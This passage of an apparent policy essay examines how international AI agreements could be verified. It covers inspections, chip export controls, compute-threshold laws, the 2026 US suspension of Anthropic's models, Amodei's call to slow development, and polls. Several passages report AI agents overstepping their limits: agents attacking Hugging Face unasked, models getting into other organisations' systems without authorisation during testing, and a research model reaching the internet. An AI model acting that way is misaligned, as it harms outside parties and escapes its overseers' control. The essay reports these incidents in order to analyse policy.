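*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that joint monitoring of data centre gates, modelled on the START inspections, would take less than two years to prepare. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that ordinary inspections could begin now, though they need many people and can't monitor a site continuously. The highest standard of auditing would include surprise visits, destructive tests of sample chips and constant monitoring for deception, but its designers call it "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could evade both on-chip and off-chip checks until research makes substantial progress, and they don't estimate when that will happen.

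The effort to make AI treaties verifiable is small given how much depends on it. About 40 people attended a workshop on the subject that Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes as the first of its kind. On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government to support tools for pacing AI, and their request may bring in funding.

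Nobody has settled who the inspectors would be. American and Soviet officials inspected each other's missiles about 850 times under the INF Treaty, according to Glaser's *Nuclear Arms Control and Verification* (2024). The chemical weapons treaty relies on about 100 international civil servants. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University, expects an AI treaty to need both national and international inspectors. Scher and colleagues give priority to American and Chinese inspectors. That suits two governments that don't trust an international body, but it gives other countries little way to confirm that the United States and China aren't both cheating.

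### Ideas and small runs

The MIRI draft's ban on research into better training methods is the hardest part to check, and Scher calls it one of the plan's weak points. Unlike uranium, an idea can be kept in someone's head. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests looking for the results of such research. Inspectors would read the code of declared training runs and treat any method not on the approved list as evidence of forbidden research. They could also examine the training data and check that nobody was using an existing AI model to do the research.

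This works only for declared chips. A state could test ideas on a small secret cluster and use them there, or try to bring them into a large monitored run, where inspectors might notice them. Such tests can require very little compute. The experiments described earlier that compared the transformer with an older design stopped at 10^18 FLOP, which a single H100 can perform in about 17 minutes. But small tests might limit what a secret team could learn. In those experiments, the transformer's advantage grew with scale, so a small test could easily have underrated it.

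Training could also be spread across many small groups of chips. Sixteen unmonitored H100s would need about two years to perform 10^24 FLOP, but a hundred such groups could do it in a week if they lost no efficiency. They would lose some, and they would have to exchange results over a network that intelligence agencies might watch. Still, the MIRI draft's limit on cluster size depends on groups being unable to combine easily. Gaming computers pose a worse version of this problem because there are far more of them. Koopmanschap and Barten leave them out of their analysis.

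### The sceptics and their critics

Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz, of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, argue that nuclear checks work because trained experts can take a physical measurement and compare it with an objective standard. They see no equivalent that would reveal a harmful AI system before it does harm. Verification researchers can reply that chips, electricity and repeated calculations are physical and can be checked whether or not a model is harmful. But this reply supports only agreements that limit inputs, and Baker and colleagues concede that proving a model used less than a certain amount of compute does not prove that it is safe.

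The next objection is that inspections would reveal too many secrets, and Vaynman and Volpe count AI among the technologies with this problem. Baker responds that Washington and Moscow told each other where their nuclear missiles were based, and that nearly every state has disclosed its nuclear plants to the IAEA. By the agency's own account, nobody had substantiated a leak of its safeguards information. It helped that hosts escort inspectors and examine their equipment. Companies may be harder to reassure than these precedents suggest, because a thief who copied a frontier model's parameters would have the whole product. The sealed room is meant to prevent such theft, but a single failure could be enough to lose the parameters.

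Sceptics also point out that one hidden site may be enough. Supporters reply that detection only needs to be good enough to deter, and that combining separate methods raises the chance of detection. If three methods each had a 40 per cent chance of exposing a secret project and were independent, together they would have a 78 per cent chance (1 − 0.6³). They may not be independent, because a government that is good at silencing whistleblowers is probably also good at hiding from spies.

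People who work on verification have raised some of the strongest cautions. Baker and colleagues warn that verification tools could expose secrets, hinder innovation and concentrate power, so they propose limiting checks to the largest uses of compute and requiring several parties to approve any penalty. Koopmanschap and Barten say legal and commercial obstacles may stop a system before technical ones do, and they acknowledge that they did not work out how Washington and Beijing would check each other's domestic enforcement. A Lawfare article by a researcher in the field calls AI verification possible but "not trivial", and closer to arms control than to everyday supervision.

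Lack of time may be the most serious difficulty. Inspectors need years to develop methods they can trust, and during those years the number of chips grows and the compute needed for a given ability falls. This seems to strengthen Baker's advice to begin with an incomplete system. A registry of chips would not commit any government to a cap, and each year without a registry adds millions of chips that somebody would later have to find.

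## Limits on AI tried so far, and public support for more

Nobody keeps an international registry of AI chips. The closest thing is a set of US export rules that since 2022 have required sellers to ask who is buying the most advanced chips and where they will go. The US government wrote these rules to hold China back, and they put no limit on American companies.

### Chip export controls

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department barred companies from selling the most advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to China without a licence. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for Chinese customers with connections between chips slow enough to comply with the rules. A year later Washington extended the rules to cover those chips, and Nvidia designed a weaker one, the H20. In 2025 the Trump administration blocked the H20, then allowed it in return for 15 per cent of the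 revenue. In December it agreed to sales of the much stronger H200 for 25 per cent. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has also made political exceptions to its rules, as it did for India, but it has never taken a share of the revenue in return.

One version of the chip export controls looked a little like O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace". In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, his administration sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy chips freely, China and other embargoed countries could buy none, and everyone else, including several NATO members, could buy only up to a cap. Governments in the middle group objected to their placement and Nvidia opposed the whole rule. The Trump administration scrapped it in May 2025, just before companies had to comply.

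The controls have clearly affected where the chips are. China has about a seventh as much of the AI compute sold since 2022 as the United States does, even counting smuggled chips. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

The gap in models is much narrower than the gap in compute. In November 2026 Amodei put American companies rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). President Trump's estimate is "at least a year, maybe a year and a half". A rough calculation shows how a sevenfold advantage in compute could produce such a short lead. If training becomes ten times more efficient each year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, a developer with a seventh of the compute is about ten months behind (log₁₀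 7 ≈ 0.85 years). If efficiency only triples, the delay is about 21 months. The calculation is crude because it uses a country's total compute, when what matters is the compute that goes into one model, and nobody knows how large the gap would be without the controls. But it suggests that denying China chips delays it by months rather than decades, and China, the most determined buyer, never agreed to the controls.

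### Compute thresholds in law

Legislators have started to write FLOP into law, as the treaty drafts would, but with higher numbers and much milder consequences.

| Law | Where the line falls | What a developer above the line must do | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, guard against theft | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 |
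| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP, with the fullest duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | January 2027 |

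None of these laws limits how large a model anyone may train. The MIRI draft would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, while California's rules for frontier models apply only above 100 times that amount. The closest any of these laws comes to a prohibition is the European Commission's power to order a company to restrict or withdraw a model that poses a serious risk.

In 2024 California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and a year later signed SB 53, which mostly requires companies to disclose information.

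Anthropic supported the disclosure laws, but by June 2026 Amodei no longer thought them sufficient. He called for compulsory tests by outside experts covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI that automates research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A Democrat and a Republican introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress that summer. Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, describes it as a federal version of the state laws with an emergency power to shut systems down. A full licensing scheme would cover only companies with very large revenues and AI budgets. The bill would also permanently override state laws, so if the responsible official chose not to enforce it, nobody else could.

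The existing laws are still useful to anyone who wants a treaty, because they make companies measure their training compute and tell a government when it passes a threshold. But they are weak evidence that any government would accept a cap.

### Washington switches off a model

Governments have gone further, and much faster, when a particular model frightened them. In April 2026, Anthropic held back its Mythos model for fear of cyberattacks. It gave access only to selected partners in a programme called Project Glasswing, and they used the model to defend their own systems. In June it launched Mythos 5 on similar terms, together with Fable 5, a scaled-back model meant to give the public much of the same ability.

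On 12 June the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its Mythos and Fable models. According to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Amazon and other companies had reportedly warned the Commerce Department about prompts that get around a model's safeguards (jailbreaks). Anthropic defended its safeguards but switched both models off for everyone to be sure of complying.

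The government restored access in stages. On 27 June it let Anthropic make Mythos 5 available again to American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, reportedly about 100 of them. Three days later it lifted the controls altogether, and Fable 5 was back on 1 July, after 19 days. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models*, Anthropic promised to add new filters for harmful cybersecurity requests, give government testers access before release, share information on jailbreaks and misuse, and provide staff for joint research. The filters were so strict at first that some routine programming requests went to an older model. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a "fragile truce".

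The law firm Greenberg Traurig sees the order as an escalation in Washington's use of export controls, and its *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI companies to consider whether they need to know their users' nationality. The episode is mixed evidence for the nuclear comparison. A government stopped a commercial AI product within a day, using powers it already had, and the company obeyed. But the order restricted who could use a finished model and left Anthropic free to train the next one. It worked only because Anthropic held the parameters, so the same order would not have stopped people from using an open-weight model. It also cut off allies along with rivals, which is roughly the reverse of Article IV of the NPT. Other countries will probably take that into account when deciding whether to rely on American models in exchange for restraint.

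The administration did not turn this into a system that others could join. Sriram Krishnan, a departing White House adviser, said that formal licensing is "never, never going to happen under President Trump". Mowshowitz, in *AI #176 Part 2*, points out that the White House was using emergency powers to hold back the most advanced models at the time, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had just come out after a delay. Companies got a voluntary review instead. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that Trump ordered officials in June to write a framework for it by 1 August. They met the deadline but planned to show the result only to companies that might take part, according to Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. A secret American standard cannot reassure Beijing in the way that IAEA safeguards can,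 because those rest on a published model agreement that lets any government see what inspectors ask of its rivals.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 12 September 2026 Amodei went beyond testing and asked the industry to slow down. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He treated the attack as a failure that could have happened at any company.

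Amodei argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have used the time well. Models then were too weak to deceive people or act on their own, so studying them for signs of danger would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This answers the objection that a delay would achieve little, but it makes the case for slowing down depend on having models that are already somewhat dangerous, which Scher and colleagues would rather not train.

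The plan starts with evaluators from outside organisations who work inside each company with access much like an employee's. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Anthropic committed to this at once, and OpenAI followed. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.

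Amodei puts coordination with China last and attaches conditions. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists restrictions on chips and chip-making equipment, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him as wanting to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible", to give them room to slow down. Any deal with Beijing would move through four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full global pause, which he considers unlikely.

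Amodei and his company have used at least three nuclear comparisons, with different implications. The September essay offers the SALT agreements as a model for a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. The November sequel compares the speed limit to a control rod, the part of a reactor that absorbs neutrons and keeps the chain reaction from running away. Anthropic has also cited the INF Treaty as a warning. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the company noted that inspections like the treaty's took decades to build and concluded that there isn't that much time. The control rod is the easiest of the three to copy, since a country can require it in its own reactors without other countries' agreement.

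The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* criticises the SALT comparison because satellites can count missiles, but nothing can measure how fast AI improves itself. It also notes that the 1963 test ban covered only tests that outsiders could detect. The power measurements described earlier suggest that a data centre training a new model often looks different from outside than one answering questions, though the column claims they look the same. But the column is right about self-improvement, which depends partly on which model a company's researchers use, and an electricity meter would not show that.

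The same column draws on a model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for limits on AI. In the model, both sides may pause, both may race, or both may want to pause but fear that the other will cheat. In the fourth outcome, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. The column interprets Amodei's essay as a plan for dealing with that outcome, with export controls to stop the sprint. In the model, however, the laggard stops sprinting when it fears catastrophe more, and a smaller supply of chips doesn't have that effect.

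China's first reactions partly support this. The state-run *Global Times* called the essay an attempt to preserve an American monopoly and shut China out of governing AI, as quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects Beijing to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently second. He argues that Washington should be ready to throttle China's AI development and use that threat to encourage both sides to slow down.

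### Support from rivals, rejection from the president

Within about two days, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had backed the call, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella had indicated agreement. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Trump's former AI adviser, David Sacks, opposed it. Sacks suspected an attempt to lock out newer competitors. He told companies afraid of their own models to slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

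Some of Amodei's critics wanted more regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that the commercial race is dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares. He doubts that the industry should police itself. Amodei says much the same, at least on paper, writing in the November essay that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

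Trump refused, calling the fear of AI "a hoax". He repeated that "whoever wins AI, wins" and said the only safeguard the country needed was a strong and clever president. Yet he also boasted that his administration had stopped AI companies, including Anthropic, from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, as Business Today's *Don't kill the Golden Goose* reports. His record fits that boast better than the word "hoax". He accepts limits that he can impose and lift himself, but resists rules that would bind his own government, as a treaty would.

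In Congress, the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, warned that hasty rules could help China, while the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, demanded immediate action, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*. Representative Ro Khanna wanted a full pause on AI that improves itself. Senator Bernie Sanders was drafting a ban on superintelligence with 20-year prison sentences for anyone who worked on it, according to Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*.

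On 29 September, about two weeks after rejecting the slowdown, Trump signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Amazon's founder and Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of checks: internal controls, an internal team that tests them, an outside auditor, and a board committee. The accord does not address the pace of AI development. It creates no legal duties, though its text allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later, and Trump called it "morally binding".

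### Companies that slowed themselves

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in this period. In August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success at tasks. From 20 September to 1 October it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company resumed with no live internet access for frontier training and a central system that can halt a job within seconds.

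Without a comparable trigger, Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on future models, except for safety work. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

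Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, was nearly speechless at how short the 14-day wait was. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of models might separate the start of full self-improvement from a dangerous level of ability. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to 12 to 18 months, about the "extra year or two" that Amodei asked for in September. Even that probably overestimates the time gained, since researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

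Meanwhile Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a field where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, a company can pause alone for weeks but would lose its place among the leaders if it paused for a year. Outside verification has also been difficult at companies that volunteered for it. Mowshowitz finds in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that embedded evaluators have not received all the access they were promised, partly because companies want to protect their intellectual property. Inspectors from a rival country would presumably get less access.

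### What Trump and Xi agreed

Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with another exchange due by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. The two leaders also adopted Trump's term "super intelligence", which he uses for AI in general. In his government's documents the term therefore includes ordinary chatbots, so a ban on "superintelligence" would first have to define it.

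Neither the United States nor China accepted any limits. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Trump told reporters the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that a leader doesn't open up its technology to the other side. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* reports that Xi said AI must develop under human control. His statement sounds more cautious but doesn't commit China to anything.

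This kind of channel has a hopeful nuclear precedent. In September 1971 Washington and Moscow promised to notify each other immediately of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and eight months later they signed SALT I. But when they made that promise they had already been negotiating over missiles for almost two years, and there are no such talks about AI. The most specific agreement between the United States and China on AI is older and narrower. In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

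### Summits and the United Nations

International diplomacy on AI has moved away from catastrophic risk. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign a declaration that said much less about danger. A year later in New Delhi, the United States signed the summit declaration but opposed any formal structure for governing AI.

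In 2025, the UN General Assembly voted to create a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The United States objected to the panel. Neither body can inspect or forbid anything. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* proposes a much stronger UN role, with a verification process that draws on experience with nuclear non-proliferation and a body with the authority to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. This is close to the 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy, and the same permanent members of the Security Council would have to agree to it.

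Nicolas Miailhe, who runs a forum for AI diplomacy, has lower expectations. In The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*, he suggests that governments first agree on definitions, as they did in the treaties to protect the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of 1985 gave countries common definitions and a place to compare data, but set no limits on the chemicals that destroy ozone. Seven weeks later scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer, and two years after that the Montreal Protocol set binding limits. The comparison is somewhat optimistic for AI, because manufacturers could replace those chemicals fairly cheaply, while nobody has a substitute for a more capable model.

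### Whether AI has had its Hiroshima

Zaidi and Dafoe argue that international ownership became American policy so quickly in 1946 largely because of the shock of the bomb. Several events in 2026 could count as comparable shocks. Mythos showed how much AI could do to break into computer systems. In the attack on Hugging Face, agents did things nobody had asked them to do. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation during testing, and Meta has disclosed an incident of its own.

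The incidents changed politics in ways that had seemed unlikely in the spring. By the end of September, rival companies had called for slower development, two of them had promised to admit outside evaluators, and a president who dismissed the danger had signed a safety accord and set up a channel with Beijing.

It is harder to say how much the incidents themselves caused. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun argues that fear of runaway agents combined with existing anger over data centres and AI companies generally to create a mass movement. Noahpinion has no explanation for why the resignation of one Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, on 8 September got so much more attention than similar departures since 2023. Expert opinion had not suddenly shifted. In a survey of AI researchers published in 2024, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or something similarly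 bad was already 5 to 10 per cent, depending on the wording.

Hiroshima made the effects of nuclear weapons undeniable, but Amodei admits that the Hugging Face attack is easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who advise the American government on AI through their company Gladstone AI, think only deaths would bring Trump and Xi to negotiate a halt. In Shapira, *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris imagines an AI failure that cuts off power to 93 million people for a month and kills two million. He adds that the technology to check whether China had stopped does not exist today.

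The response to Chernobyl may be the better comparison for what has happened so far. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had negotiated a convention that obliges them to warn one another of nuclear accidents but does not limit reactors. The Trump-Xi channel is a weaker version of the same response.

A shock can also make a race worse. After Hiroshima, Americans proposed a plan for international control, but Stalin tried to build a bomb as fast as he could. An incident that shows how powerful AI is, as Mythos did, gives a government a reason not to fall behind. An incident in which a developer loses control is a reason for restraint, even if the rival carries on. Both kinds happened in 2026. Trump seems to have seen a reason not to fall behind and Amodei a reason for restraint, though Amodei also wants to keep the lead.

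### What the polls found

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. More than 100,000 people eventually signed. The range of signatories is impressive, but they chose to sign, so the total doesn't show how many other people disagree.

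Polls with representative samples find majorities for caution, though they measure quite different things.

| Who asked | Sample | What people chose |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov for the campaign group ControlAI, January 2025 | 2,344 British adults | 60% would outlaw the development of "smarter-than-human" AI |
| Gallup, spring 2025 | 3,128 American adults | 80% want rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly |
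| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 American adults | 64% say nobody should build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever; 5% want it as fast as possible |
| AP-NORC, autumn 2026 | American adults | 64% say AI is developing "too fast", 27% "about right", 8% "too slow" |

Two of these results are the same number but measure different opinions. The Future of Life Institute's 64 per cent combines people who never want superhuman AI with people who would accept it once it was safe. Amodei could sincerely belong to the second group, yet he opposes a pause. The AP-NORC question is about speed and mentions neither superintelligence nor a ban. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) reports the poll's results and lists reasons people may want AI to slow down, including jobs, inequality, and the electricity that data centres use. The MIRI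 draft would do little for someone who objects to a nearby data centre, because it keeps existing models running.

Support for the same proposal can vary with the wording of the question. In April 2023, two polls asked Americans about a six-month pause in training the largest models. Around 60 per cent supported it in YouGov's poll, and 51 per cent did in a differently worded poll by the research group Rethink Priorities. If a small change in wording can shift support by about ten points, adding "even if China continues" to the question, or naming a drug that the pause might delay, could plausibly shift it more. Campaign groups paid for two of the four polls in the table, and they had no reason to mention such drawbacks.

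There is little evidence about public opinion in China. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. Ipsos recruits online, so its Chinese sample is more urban and educated than the population. In 2023, the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence in Beijing asked 566 people about the pause proposal, and about 27 per cent supported it. That sample was not representative either, and the survey predates everything described in this section. Public enthusiasm for AI might make a cap awkward for Chinese leaders to explain, but they could sign one without a popular vote.

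In the United States, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, which is why the Harrises call an AI treaty a non-starter. The history of the nuclear test ban supports their view. In June 1999 a poll found that 82 per cent of Americans wanted the Senate to approve the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would have ended underground tests as well. In October the Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48. Its opponents in Washington cared about it much more than its supporters among the public did.

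But the deal between Trump and Xi that the Harrises expect after a disaster would not have to be a treaty. SALT I limited missile launchers through an interim agreement that both houses of Congress approved by simple majorities, and the 2015 Iran deal took effect without congressional approval. An AI agreement could take effect in either of these ways, but a later president could leave it as easily as Trump left the Iran deal.
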